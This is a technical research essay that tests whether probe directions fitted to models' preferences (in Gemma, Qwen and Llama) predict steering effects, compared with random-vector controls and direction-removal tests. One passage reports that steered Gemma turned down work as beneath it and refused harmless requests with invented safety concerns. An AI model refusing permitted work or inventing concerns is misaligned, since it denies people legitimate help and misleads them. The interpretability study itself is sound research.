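A rate of 1% corresponds to a probit of −2.33 and a rate of 99% to +2.33, so the whole swing is about 4.65 probits. Only half of that, a shift of 2.33 probits at a dose of 6%, is an independent result. Each run pushes one task up and the other down, so a run that counts as choosing the steered task at +6% also counts as rejecting the other task at −6%. The curve therefore has to be symmetric, as Gilg and colleagues note, and its symmetry is no evidence that the model responds equally to positive and negative pushes.

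That number is imprecise, because small differences near 100% are large in probits. A rate reported as 99% could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%, or 2.17 to 2.58 probits. With the 600 responses behind the paper's error bars, the 95% interval for an observed 99% runs from about 97.8% to 99.5%, or 2.0 to 2.6 probits, and the true interval is wider because many of the responses come from the same pairs. Occasional errors add to the uncertainty, because a model that answered at random on 2% of trials would level off at 99% however large the dose.

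Pooling pairs adds a bigger uncertainty. As derived earlier, the pooled curve understates the shift in each pair by a factor that depends on how much the pairs' unsteered preferences vary. If the model was indifferent in every pair before steering, a pooled shift of 2.33 probits implies the same shift in each pair. If the unsteered probits had a standard deviation of 1, the shift per pair would be 3.3, and if it was 2, the shift would be 5.2. So the observed endpoint is compatible with gains that differ by more than a factor of two.

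The rates also exclude trials without a usable choice. Between 89% and 92% of outputs contained a readable choice at every dose tested, including zero, and refusals stayed near their unsteered level, so the exclusions cannot have produced the swing, though they could affect its size. In the worst case, where every excluded trial at +6% was a rejection of the steered task, the rate would be 88% and the shift 1.2 probits. The endpoint is also somewhat arbitrary, because Gilg and colleagues settled on the dose range after seeing results. Stopping at 4% would have given a smaller swing.

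Calculating a gain also means dividing the observed shift by a predicted one, but Gilg and colleagues do not compare the observed shifts with shifts computed from the fitted utilities. They give doses only as shares of the average activation length. To convert these doses into predicted shifts, other researchers would need that length at layer 23, the length of the probe's weight vector, and a check that the probe's scale holds at the steered tokens. Gilg and colleagues have released their code, and Gemma's weights are open, so others could make this calculation and rerun the steering at smaller doses.

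The prediction may depend on which tasks went into the fit. Gilg and colleagues refitted the utilities and the layer-32 probe five times, leaving out one source of tasks each time. The utilities barely changed, correlating with the original ones at 0.93 or more. The probe directions changed more, with cosine similarities to the original direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) ranging from 0.96 down to 0.71. The lowest came from the fit without Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. If the model used exactly the original direction, a push of the same length along the direction fitted without Alpaca would change the model's value by only 71% as much.

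### Steering one task at a time

Under the additive prediction, steering a single task should shift the probit half as much as steering both, whatever d is, so this part of the prediction can be checked without knowing the probe's scale. As long as the unsteered preferences are roughly normally distributed, pooling flattens both curves by the same factor and doesn't change the ratio.

For the default model, half of 2.33 probits would take the pooled rate from 12% to 88%, a swing of about 75 points. The observed single-task swing was about 50 points.

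Gilg and colleagues give exact endpoints for both kinds of steering in a related experiment, in which Gemma played an evil character. The last column below is calculated from the two-task results on the assumption that shifts add:

| Where the character's description stood | Both tasks steered | One task steered | One task, if shifts add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same turn as the tasks | 5.9% to 94.1% | 25.7% to 71.9% | 21.7% to 78.3% |
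| An earlier turn | 9.9% to 90.1% | 31.4% to 67.6% | 26.0% to 74.0% |

Measured in probits, single-task steering produced 79% of the predicted shift in the first case and 73% in the second. Both results are fairly close for a prediction with no adjustable constants, but both fall short. Random errors near the ceiling could not explain the shortfall, because they would hide part of the two-task effect, and correcting for them would make the shortfall larger.

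The additive prediction fails much more clearly in the benign pairs mentioned earlier than in the averages. In those pairs, pushing a task down completely controlled the choice, but pushing one up left its choice rate at roughly 50%. An additive shift would have raised it to about 88%.

Gilg and colleagues suggest saturation, meaning that Gemma already values most benign tasks so highly that a further push adds little. The limit has to be on value itself, because a choice rate of 50% has room to rise. Two of their other results support this explanation. In pairs that included a harmful task, which the default model values less, pushes up and down had effects of nearly equal size. When Gemma played the evil character, who dislikes constructive tasks, pushing up one of two benign tasks raised the rate at which Gemma chose it above 70%.

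When both tasks in a benign pair are steered, with saturation nearly all the effect would come from the task pushed down, so the expected shift would be about d/s instead of 2d/s. An experimenter who did not know this would find a gain of about one half and might mistakenly attribute it to the length of the probe's weight vector.

However, the limit may not be natural. Gemma distinguishes between benign tasks in its ordinary choices; the earlier post reports that it strongly prefers mathematics and fiction, for instance. If value were flat across all benign tasks, their fitted utilities would be close together. A push of 6% may instead move a well-liked task beyond anything the model normally represents, but this can't be determined without a value for d.

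Large positive doses can also change the model's attitude in ways that have little to do with wanting a task more. When Gilg and colleagues steered open-ended conversations at +5%, Gemma began to assert preferences and turned down work as beneath it. At −5%, it refused harmless requests and made up safety concerns to justify refusing. Those runs did not confine the vector to one task in a pair, so they are only weak evidence that steering far in the positive direction produces some disdain along with eagerness.

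### Close pairs and lopsided pairs

The utility model predicts that steering will shift choices by the same amount, in probits, whether the gap in utility between two tasks is small or large. Gilg and colleagues did not split their results by the size of the gap. Their closest comparison is between types of pair, since a harmful and a benign task usually differ more in utility than two benign ones. Steering both tasks moved the choice rate across almost its full range for every type of pair.

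This shows that steering can overcome strong preferences. If the unsteered model picks the benign task 95% of the time, getting it to pick the harmful one 95% of the time takes a shift of 3.3 probits. The result is much weaker evidence that the shifts were equal across pair types, because large doses produce similar choice rates even when the gaps between tasks differ. Suppose the tasks are tied in one group of pairs and 2 probits apart in another, and the experimenter steers towards each task in turn. With a shift of 4 probits, the model would pick the task it was steered towards almost 100% of the time in the first group and 99% in the second, averaged over both directions. With a shift of 1 probit, the rates would be 84% and 58%.

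The doses of 1% and 2% are therefore more useful than the endpoints for testing whether shifts add. An experimenter could group the pairs by the difference in fitted utility between their two options, then check whether each group follows the curve predicted from that difference at those doses. The 300 pairs in the earlier post can't be used for this test because Gilg chose them for their intermediate choice rates.

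### Steering other personas

Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma while it played six characters, using the direction they had fitted to the default assistant. The characters included a mathematician with no patience for creative writing, a strategist who seeks power, and the sadist who was the evil character in the earlier experiment. Steering both tasks moved the average choice rate from about 5% to 95%. The change for individual characters ranged from 81 to 96 percentage points.

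These swings are shifts of about 1.3 to 2.1 probits each way, compared with 2.3 for the default assistant. If one direction represented value in the same unit for every character, the shifts within each pair would be the same across characters. The differences might mean that the direction fits some characters less well. They might also come from pooling the pairs, because a character with stronger likes and dislikes starts from more extreme choice rates, which flatten the pooled curve. Fitting each pair separately would distinguish these explanations.

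When Gemma played the evil character, it chose the benign task if the experimenters applied a positive push to that task, even though this went against the character's description. This also helps rule out that the direction just makes Gemma follow its instructions more closely, since the push should then have favoured harmful tasks whichever task it was applied to.

The probe's accuracy at predicting a character's preferences was a poor guide to how well steering worked. The assistant's probe predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of only 0.24, yet steering along the same direction moved that character's choices by 88 points. This may be partly because predicting utilities requires the probe to rank many tasks correctly from the activations they produce by themselves, whereas steering only requires later layers to respond when a vector is added along the direction.

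### A more accurate probe that barely steers

Steering had much less effect on Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model, than on Gemma. A probe at layer 38 predicted Qwen's utilities with a correlation of 0.946, better than the 0.874 at the layer where Gemma responded most. But steering Qwen at layer 38 with a dose of 5% produced a swing of only 6 points, compared with 94 in Gemma. The gap is wider on the probit scale, at about 0.15 probits against 3.8. Gilg and colleagues tried five other layers in Qwen, and none gave a larger effect.

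The paper describes this experiment as a pilot, and it used only ten pairs. With so few, the result depends heavily on the model's unsteered preferences. If the model preferred one task in every pair by, say, 4 probits, a shift of 1.9 probits in each direction would produce a pooled swing of less than 2 percentage points. Steering could therefore have had the same effect on value as in Gemma while barely changing the choices.

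Results at larger doses make that explanation less likely. Gilg and colleagues increased the dose at layer 38 until the added vector was twice as long as a typical activation. A growing shift in value should eventually overcome even a strong preference, but the swing stayed between 5 and 17 points with no consistent trend. These results don't rule out the explanation, because vectors of that size may have damaged the computation before they could reverse any choices.

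A more serious limitation is that none of the layers tested in Qwen falls within the range of depths where steering worked in Gemma. Those were layers 17 to 26, which are 27% to 42% of the way through the network. The six layers tested in Qwen are at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90%. Steering at 79% depth did not work in Gemma either. Qwen may still respond to steering at an untested layer.

Gilg and colleagues point to a different cause, Qwen's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's components. They cite other work in which steering with single directions is less effective in such models. Steering Qwen at the missing depths and measuring the log-odds of the two answers for each pair would test both explanations, since the log-odds would reveal a shift even where the choice stayed the same.

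### Stereotypes and gambles

In *SCoUT*, a study of stereotypes, Wu, Li and Xue began with the same steps. They showed language models two social groups at a time, such as doctors and lawyers, and asked which was warmer or more competent. From the answers, they fitted Thurstonian utilities for 98 groups. These utilities measure how the model judges the groups, not which groups it prefers.

They then trained ridge probes on Llama-3.3-70B's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The best head predicted a group's warmth with a rank correlation of 0.83 and its competence with a rank correlation of 0.90. They steered the model by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the most predictive heads while it wrote.

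Wu and colleagues measured the effect of steering on reviews of professors that the model wrote. A separate classifier scored how communal, or roughly how warm, the language was. The average score was 57.5 without steering, 40.4 with a multiplier of −30 and 86.7 with a multiplier of +30. Positive steering raised the score for all eight combinations of race and gender, while negative steering lowered it for seven and raised it by 7.7 points for Hispanic men.

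These results show that directions fitted to comparisons can influence quite different behaviour, but the fitted utilities don't predict how large the effects should be. A utility difference implies how often the model should call one group warmer than another, but nothing definite about a classifier's score for a review. Wu and colleagues also standardised the utilities, so predicting the effect in probits would require the original scale. The direct test would be to repeat the pairwise questions while steering the tokens that name one group.

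Fan and colleagues simulated participants in economic experiments and measured their choices. Their probe, which did not use fitted utilities, was a classifier trained to predict from the activation at the end of the prompt whether Llama-3.3-70B took the gamble or the certain payment. It was right on 82% of unseen trials from their preference tasks.

Without steering, the model took the gamble half the time when the prize was about 125 tokens. By adjusting the dose, Fan and colleagues moved that switching point to targets between roughly 30 and 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens. The error is small because they searched for the right dose, so it does not confirm a prediction.

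At the low end of that range, the gamble pays 30 tokens at best, while the other option pays 50 for certain. Someone who only wants more tokens would never prefer the gamble, whatever their attitude to risk. Steering must therefore have added something in favour of the gamble itself, such as a liking for gambling or a push towards that answer. The published prompt always lists the certain payment first and the gamble second, so a push towards the second option would produce the same choices.

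The pattern was similar in the ultimatum game, where the model accepts or rejects an offered share of 100 tokens and both sides get nothing if it refuses. Steering moved the smallest offer the model would accept towards targets of 30 to 60 tokens, but increasing the dose had less effect at the largest doses.

Fan and colleagues also compared intended and achieved effects when they steered creativity. They asked for unusual uses of a brick, set a target score and had GPT-5 rate the answers from 1 to 10. Raising the target from 3 to 9 raised the average rating from about 4.0 to 8.2, or 70% of the intended change. This ratio resembles a gain, but the experimenters chose the intended change themselves. To test fitted utilities, they would have to calculate the expected shift from the model's earlier choices.

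## What does a comparison with random directions of equal norm show?

Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma with a random vector as long as their value direction, and it had no effect on the model's choices. Outperforming random vectors of the same length is not enough to show that a direction is specific to its concept, because nearly every account of steering, including the utility model, predicts that a random vector will do almost nothing. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) notes that researchers often claim specificity on this basis. The control is more informative if the experimenter uses many random directions and measures how much their effects vary.

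### Why a random vector does so little

In a space of n dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n. A vector's squared cosines with n perpendicular axes add up to 1, and a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each squared cosine averages 1/n. Gemma-3-27B's activations have 5,376 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.014.

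Adding a random vector as long as δ therefore changes the probe's estimate by about 1.4% of d. At the largest dose Gilg and colleagues report, steering along the value direction shifted the pooled choice rate by 2.33 probits. A typical random vector should then shift it by about 0.03 probits, which would raise a choice rate of 50% to 51.3%. With 600 responses, the standard error of the rate is 2 percentage points, so the experiment would probably not detect this effect even if the utility model were exactly right.

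The same calculation applies to a direction that marks an option as "the one to pick" or one that promotes an answer letter. A null result with random vectors rules out little more than the idea that any vector of the same norm would have the same effect. The balanced design of Gilg and colleagues had already made that idea implausible.

Random vectors would be more useful as a control for steering a single task. Disrupting a task's tokens might make the task less attractive whichever way it is steered. This would strengthen downward steering and partly cancel upward steering, much like the asymmetry in Gemma's benign pairs. Disruption alone is unlikely to explain that asymmetry, because pairs with a harmful task responded almost equally to steering in both directions. Adding random vectors to one task's tokens would directly measure how much disruption contributes.

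### Estimating a cosine from random effects

Suppose that later layers respond linearly to the added vector, so that adding δ to an option's tokens raises the option's value by r·δ. The vector r is the model's true readout, which may differ from the probe's weights w. If θ is the angle between w and r, then

effect of the value direction = |r| |δ| cos θ,

typical effect of a random direction = |r| |δ| / √n,

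ratio of the two = √n cos θ.

In Gemma, √n is about 73. A value direction that matched the readout exactly would have 73 times the effect of a typical random vector, and one with a cosine of 0.5 would have 37 times. The lengths of r and δ cancel, so the estimate doesn't depend on the probe's scale, which is the main uncertainty in calculating a gain.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that the value direction shifted choices by about 17 percentage points, while the random control had a mean effect of −0.8 points with a standard deviation of 2.3. If 2.3 is the spread across many random vectors, the calculation gives a ratio of 17/2.3 ≈ 7.4 and a cosine of about 0.10.

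That estimate is probably too low, because sampling noise widens the spread. If each vector's effect came from 600 responses, for example, noise alone would contribute a standard deviation of about 2 points. Removing it would leave a true spread of about 1.1 points and raise the cosine to about 0.2. If the value direction matched the readout exactly, the true spread would be 0.23 points. Measuring effects that small by sampling would take almost 50,000 responses per vector. Reading the log-odds from the model would take less compute, since the prompt tells Gemma to begin its answer with "Task A:" or "Task B:".

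However, the post doesn't say what the standard deviation was calculated over, and it describes the control as "a random unit vector", which may mean that Gilg used only one. If so, the 2.3 points might measure variation between doses or between pairs, and the cosine couldn't be calculated from either. The mean effect couldn't be used instead, because a single vector with an effect of −0.8 points is compatible with a typical random effect anywhere from 0.4 to 26 points.

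A cosine of 0.1 is small for a direction that is supposed to be the model's readout, but it is seven times what chance would typically produce. Gilg and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of seven personas. The probes had an average cosine of only 0.09 with one another, although each predicted the other personas' utilities to some extent.

A low cosine doesn't rule out a gain of 1, because the gain is |r| cos θ / |w|, where r is the readout vector, w is the probe's weight vector, and θ is the angle between them. But at a cosine of 0.1, r would have to be ten times as long as w to give a gain of 1. If w were the true readout plus components that don't affect later layers, the gain would equal the squared cosine, or 0.01. Comparing with random directions therefore can't replace the test of gain, though it can help explain a low gain.

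A researcher with access to the model's weights can also calculate the readout as a gradient, the change in log-odds per unit of movement in each dimension. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed such gradients at the last token before the answer. A gradient describes only very small pushes, whereas random vectors can be tested at the dose used for steering. If the two methods give clearly different cosines, the response is probably not linear at that dose.

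Both estimates also depend on how the experimenter averages over pairs. A random vector may raise the first option's value in some pairs and lower it in others, so its average effect can be near zero even if it changes many individual choices. The ratio of average effects gives the cosine with the average readout. Reporting the spread of effects across pairs as well would show whether random vectors change individual choices.

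### How many random directions?

The standard deviation of effects across random vectors is a useful basis for comparison, but their mean is a poor one. A random vector and its reverse are equally likely, so in a linear system the effects average to zero however strongly each vector steers. Estimating the standard deviation takes more than a handful of random vectors.

If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the estimate with five random vectors, from 0.76 to 1.46 times with 20, and from 0.84 to 1.25 times with 50. About 50 vectors therefore give a useful estimate if the experimenter measures each effect precisely enough or subtracts the sampling variance.

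Ranking the steering vector among random vectors can require more than 100 of them. With 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, which occurs when the steering vector beats them all. Luo and colleagues compared their vector with three kinds of control and required significance at 0.01 after correcting for the three comparisons, so 100 vectors of each kind would have been too few. They calculated that they needed at least 299 of each kind and used 320.

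### A clean null and a noisy one

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) found that the random control had almost no effect. They gave Qwen 0.8B pairs of documents that supported conflicting answers to a question, and found a direction that predicted which document the model would follow. They steered the model on 100 questions with the documents in both orders, and compared the results with those for a random vector perpendicular to the steering direction.

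| Condition | Answers following document 2 | Log-odds | Shift from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 51.5% | 0.06 | – |
| Largest push towards document 2 | 74.7% | 1.08 | +1.02 |
| Largest push towards document 1 | 32.2% | −0.74 | −0.80 |
| Random direction, across doses | 51.0% to 52.3% | 0.04 to 0.09 | −0.02 to +0.03 |

The steering effects are at least 25 times as large as those of the random control, but this ratio can't be converted into a cosine because the control was a single direction. About 8% of random vectors have less than a tenth of the typical effect, so one vector with almost no effect is weak evidence about the others. Making the control exactly perpendicular to the steering vector barely changes the control, because a random vector in a high-dimensional space is already nearly perpendicular.

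The pattern of changed answers is better evidence against general damage. The push towards document 2 switched 41 answers to that document and one away from it, and the opposite push switched 35 answers to document 1 and one away from it. A model that had begun to guess would have switched answers in both directions. In a second model, Gemma 3 1B, steering changed only 28 of 960 answers, but 27 of those changes were in the predicted direction. A random vector changed two answers.

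Random directions can have substantial effects at larger doses. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied whether models settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. Their steering direction was the average activation before "yes" answers minus the average before "no" answers. They added this difference, scaled by up to 20, at every token the model generated, in five models and on four kinds of question. For the control, they drew a new random vector for each of 50 questions, perpendicular to the steering direction and equal in length.

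The share of answers that the random vectors flipped generally levelled off near 50%. Guessing would produce the same rate on a balanced question with two answers, and Cox and colleagues interpret the result as a loss of reasoning ability. The probe direction flipped more answers in every case. The gap was widest in the larger models, mainly because random vectors flipped fewer of their answers.

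Flip rates above 50% are the strongest part of this evidence because guessing alone would not produce them. Lower rates are harder to interpret because vectors of equal length can do different amounts of damage. If a random vector flips 30% of answers and the steering vector flips 45%, the steering vector may simply have made the model guess more often, on 90% of questions instead of 60%.

### Matching disruption instead of length

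*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) addressed this problem by scaling each random vector until it changed the model's next-token probabilities about as much as the steering vector did, measured on 48 prompts about other behaviours. Raj also used random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, and vectors made from the original training pairs after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples within pairs.

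The experiments covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At 109 settings of layer and dose, selected on separate data, steering changed the average probability of the target answer by 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction. The three kinds of control vector, which were equal in length, matched on disruption, or built from shuffled labels, all had average effects close to zero, as expected from symmetry. Raj therefore also counted how often steering exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the 20 control vectors at each setting. It did so at 96% of settings for the equal-length vectors, 84% for the disruption-matched vectors, and 72.5% for the shuffled-label vectors.

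With only 20 vectors, that percentile lies between the two largest effects, so another random vector would exceed it 5% to 10% of the time. The overall success rates are much higher than this. Success at any one setting is still weak evidence, and Raj treats the comparison as descriptive. Equal length was the easiest of the three standards to beat, so a paper that reports only that control may overstate how unusual its direction is.

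Shuffled labels are a harder control partly because shuffling doesn't remove the original direction. Luo and colleagues measured this for a vector that reduces sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. Its cosine with ordinary random vectors had a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.58 for shuffled vectors, a quarter of which had a cosine above 0.5. Each training pair's difference has a sizeable component along the shared direction. Reversing half of the pairs at random usually leaves some of that component, and rescaling the result to full length makes it large again. Using more training pairs doesn't help, because the shared component and the rest of the vector shrink at the same rate.

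Only 4 of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the original, and all four had cosines above 0.80 with it. They were nearly copies of the original direction, so their larger effects are hardly evidence against it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines of shuffled vectors with this comparison. For a value direction, the closest equivalent control would be to shuffle the fitted utilities among tasks before training the probe, and the cosines with the original direction should be checked there too.

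Their ordinary random vectors, which they matched on disruption, also raised the log-odds of the less sycophantic answer by 1.12 on average, 26.5% of the steering vector's 4.23. If the model responded linearly, the random vectors' effects would have averaged zero, so some of the effect came from disturbing the model in any direction. Reversing the steering vector changed the log-odds by −3.90, which shows that disturbance explains little of the steering vector's effect. Testing only the positive direction against an assumed baseline of zero could not have shown this.

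### Controls that resemble the steering vector

Natural activations vary much more along some directions than others, but a random vector spreads its length evenly over all of them, so most of it lies in directions where activations vary little. Gao and colleagues made ten of their controls stricter by drawing random vectors with the same pattern of variation as natural activations. Luo and colleagues instead drew random vectors from the eight dimensions in which activations varied most. The top 5% of these had at least 91% of the steering vector's effect, compared with 56% for ordinary random vectors.

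A direction that has a much larger effect than random vectors may still not represent the intended meaning. Gao and colleagues built steering vectors from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then changed which letter stood for which meaning. With the original letters, steering favoured the target answer by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale, after subtracting the average effect of five random vectors of equal length. When A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the vectors still favoured the original target letters by 3.00, but their effect on the target meanings was −0.33, which shows that they had mostly promoted letters.

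A component with 15.4% of the vectors' squared length kept 96.3% of this letter effect. The cosine between the full vector and the part that produced the effect was therefore at most about 0.39, so a vector can steer strongly even when most of it is inert. Gao and colleagues steered at the last token before the answer, where letters are especially likely to matter, while Gilg and colleagues steered at the tasks' own tokens.

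| Control | What its failure to steer rules out | What could still explain the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Any push of this length would work | Any specific direction that affects choices |
| Random vector matched on disruption | Any equally disruptive push would work | The same, including letters and markers |
| Random vector matched to natural variation | Any push along common patterns of activity would work | One particular pattern, such as topic |
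| Vector trained on shuffled labels | The training method gives such a vector whatever the labels | A feature that happens to go with the labels |
| Direction for topic or length | Changing the apparent topic or length would be enough | Features that nobody tested |

The most relevant alternatives to a value direction are directions for topic and task length, because a model may favour mathematics or short tasks. An experimenter could train probes for these properties on the same activations and steer with the resulting vectors, scaled to the same norm as the value vector. The experimenter could also steer along the perpendicular directions, mentioned earlier, that predict utilities on familiar topics. Gilg and colleagues found that these directions largely fail to predict utilities on topics left out of training, and conclude that they encode features of particular topics. Steering along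 them would test whether predicting utilities in the training pool is enough for a direction to control choices.

The utility model can pass this test even if these directions shift choices. The predicted change in value is w·δ for any added vector δ, so a control with a cosine of c to the value direction should shift choices by c times as much. For instance, if the direction for longer tasks has a cosine of −0.2, steering along it should make an option less attractive, by a fifth of the value direction's effect. An experimenter could plot observed against predicted shifts for dozens of directions and check whether they fall on one line through zero, with a slope equal to the gain. If a topic direction perpendicular to w steered choices strongly, that would show that choices depend on something the probe doesn't capture.

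Luo and colleagues plotted effects against cosines for 960 control vectors. Larger cosines went with larger effects, with rank correlations of 0.94 among shuffled vectors and 0.84 among those from the eight main dimensions. But the effects were not proportional to the cosines, since vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the full effect. The vectors caused equal disruption and therefore differed in length, so this result doesn't refute a linear readout. Repeating the comparison with vectors of equal length, at doses small enough for a linear response, would show whether the probe's weights predict the effects of directions other than its own.

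## Can a direction steer choices without being what the model normally uses?

Steering shows whether a direction can move choices, but not whether the model uses it when nobody is steering. Researchers check the latter with a removal test, in which they delete the part of each activation that lies along the direction and see whether ordinary choices change. In Gemma, adding the value direction controlled almost every choice, but deleting it left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged.

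### What removal should do at a given gain

Let v be the value direction scaled to a length of 1. Deleting it replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − (v·x)v.

Afterwards the probe gives every option the same score. If the model chose only by comparing these scores, its choice rates would all move to 50%, apart from position effects.

If the direction carries only part of the model's preferences, the gain determines how much should remain. Suppose the probe is well calibrated at the tokens in question, so that options separated by D probits in ordinary choices also differ by D probits on the probe's scale. Deleting the direction removes that difference, just as steering the pair by −D would. With a gain of g, the choice shifts by −gD, which leaves a preference of

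(1 − g)D.

Deleting the direction removes the preference at a gain of 1 and weakens it by a tenth at a gain of 0.1. This assumes that later layers respond linearly and that the experimenter steers and deletes at the same layer and tokens.

A direction with a low gain can still control choices, because a steering dose can be far larger than any natural difference. At a gain of 0.1, adding a difference of 20 probits on the probe's scale would shift a choice by 2 probits. Deleting the direction removes only the natural difference.

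### Deleting the value direction in Gemma

Gilg and colleagues deleted the direction from every token's activation at one or more layers, then had Gemma choose between the same pairs of tasks again. For each pair, they compared the modified model's most frequent choice over three runs with the unmodified model's. The choices matched for 98% to 99% of pairs at every layer tested. Those layers included layer 23, where steering works best, so the result can't be explained by deleting the direction only at layers where steering would also fail.

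If all of Gemma's preferences had passed through this direction, deleting it would have left the model close to guessing, and about half of its choices would have matched its original ones. The result counts against a gain near 1 under the simple linear account. It is weaker evidence against partial dependence, because a weakened preference usually still favours the same task. If deletion halved a preference of 4 probits, the most frequent choice in three runs would change about 0.2% of the time, compared with about 7% for a preference of 2 probits. Comparing choice rates or log-odds before and after deletion would be a more sensitive test.

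As a control, Gilg and colleagues deleted five random directions in the same way, and only 75% to 96% of choices stayed the same. This is surprising, since a random direction typically accounts for about 1.4% of an activation's length, and adding much longer random vectors had no effect in the steering experiment. The discrepancy may partly be because the steering experiment measured an average effect, whereas the removal test counted every changed choice. It is still odd that deleting a direction that controls choices changes fewer of them than deleting a random one.

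Gilg and colleagues think the simplest interpretation is that the model's choices depend on many directions, so this one is not essential, while deleting a random direction may disturb several that the model does use. They also allow for a weaker interpretation, that deleting any single direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter, and say that ruling it out would require deleting several at once. The random controls count against this, because each removed a single direction and they changed up to a quarter of choices. However, there may have been little activity along the value direction in particular.

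They claim that at least one direction both predicts and steers preferences, but not that it is the only one. They found the perpendicular directions mentioned earlier by training a probe, deleting its direction from the stored activations, training a new probe on what remained, and repeating this several times. The new probes predicted utilities on familiar topics almost as well as the original, but only the original direction generalised to new topics.

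The later directions may encode more than features of particular topics. When the model played other personas, the second direction predicted each persona's utilities about as well as the first (median correlations of 0.55 and 0.58). The third did worse, especially for personas whose instructions reversed the model's usual preferences. Preference information that changes with the persona therefore seems to occupy at least two dimensions.

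### When the information survives the deletion

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that deleting one direction cannot show whether a model needs the information a probe reads from it. If an activation holds two copies of a quantity, a probe may use one while the model uses the other. Deleting the probe's direction then disables the probe and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Training a new probe after the deletion tests whether a copy remains. In Jiang's experiments on small sequence models, the new probe recovered the original accuracy in almost every case.

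The repeated probes in Gemma amount to the same check. After Gilg and colleagues deleted the value direction, a new probe at layer 32 could still predict utilities on familiar topics. If Gemma used the directions that remained, it would have chosen much as before, so the removal test does not show that Gemma can choose without any linear representation of value.

Jiang also compared deleting one direction with deleting many on two tasks, one of which was to track whether a string contained an odd number of ones. The models lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when a single direction was deleted. Jiang then kept deleting probe directions until a new probe did no better than chance or 100 directions were gone. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, the models lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy, compared with at most 4% when Jiang deleted the same number of random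 directions. In one run, however, the model still solved the task after 23 deletions had made the information unreadable, so a null result doesn't always mean that too few directions were deleted.

Applying this method to utilities raises a difficulty that Jiang's tasks avoid. Topic helps to predict utility, so deleting every direction that predicts utility would also delete much of the model's information about topic. The model might then choose differently because it could no longer distinguish mathematics from fiction, even if it had never represented value. An experimenter would need to check that the model could still recognise and describe the tasks after the deletion.

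Deleting a single direction is sometimes enough to change a model's behavior. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting one direction cut the number of "derailed" responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 on one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 on the other. Deleting a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed responses. The experiment deleted the direction at all 80 layers, because otherwise later layers can write it back. So deleting only one dimension did not guarantee a null result in Gemma.

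Removal can also fail to change behaviour because the behaviour was absent to begin with. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), steering made models express distress, but deleting the same directions left their ordinary answers unchanged. The paper limits its conclusion to that baseline, because deletion can't reduce distress in text that doesn't express any. Pairwise choices are a better setting for removal, because the unsteered model has clear preferences that a deletion could weaken. Experimenters should also measure whether a deletion worked. In the same paper, removing a different direction at each layer reduced activity along the measured direction by only about 40%.

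### A dose taken from the model's own activity

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, came closest to steering with a dose that the model would produce by itself. They had Qwen3-4B move through a text maze in which one kind of tile added 15 points and another subtracted 15. In every episode, an unavoidable wind carried the model onto one of these tiles. In some episodes, a message announced which tile three steps in advance, while matched episodes had no message.

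Their direction was the average activation after good outcomes minus the average after bad ones, so the experiment used no fitted utilities. They measured how far a bad announcement normally moved the activation along this direction. They then added the same displacement at the last token before each move in episodes without an announcement.

| What the model received | Share of moves that changed |
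|---|---|
| Bad announcement | about 41% |
| Good announcement | about 24% |
| Natural displacement along the direction | 3.8% |
| Eight perpendicular vectors of the same length | at most 1% each |
| Three times the natural displacement | about 21% |
| Six times the natural displacement | about 50% |

The direction clearly affects moves more than the controls do. But a displacement of the size the bad announcement normally causes changed less than a tenth as many moves as the announcement itself. Matching the announcement's effect would take roughly five times that displacement. An experiment that tested only the largest dose would have shown strong control but not this shortfall.

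The ratio of 3.8 to 41 is not itself a gain, because the share of changed moves isn't proportional to the shift in log-odds. In this experiment, the share rose faster than the dose. The announcement also gives the model more information than good or bad, since it specifies a tile and a time. It stays in the prompt, where it is available to every layer, while Li and colleagues added the displacement at a single token and layer.

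Still, the shortfall suggests how a value direction could have a low gain. A probe trained on fitted utilities attributes the whole utility difference between two options to its direction, even if the model represents part of that difference elsewhere. Suppose two tasks differ by 1 probit in ordinary choices, and the direction is responsible for a tenth of that. A well-calibrated probe's readings for the two tasks would still differ by 1, because the things that make a task preferable tend to occur together. But adding 1 unit along the direction would shift choices by only 0.1 probit, so the gain would be 0.1.

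The same could be true of Gemma, where a dose of 6% might be many times the difference between ordinary tasks along the value direction. An experimenter could check this without steering, by running the two-task prompts and measuring how much v·x varies from task to task at the tokens where Gilg and colleagues added the vector.

### Removal before and after training on the maze

Li and colleagues also deleted the direction in episodes with an announcement. This changed 8.2% of individual moves, while deleting a random direction changed about 0.5%. Good and bad announcements still led to different moves on 30.3% of turns, compared with 31.3% without the deletion. The model's moves depended somewhat on the direction, but its reaction to the announcement hardly did. A removal test of preferences should therefore report how much the preferences weaken, as well as how many choices change.

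In a broader version, they removed the direction at three layers and compared the model's probabilities for its four possible moves after good and bad announcements. Removal shrank the difference between the probabilities after good and bad announcements by 1.8%, indistinguishable from zero. They then trained the model on mazes with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns points, and repeated the test. Removal now shrank the difference by 19.3%, while removing random directions had no comparable effect. The direction had also become much better at predicting how many points the model had yet to earn.

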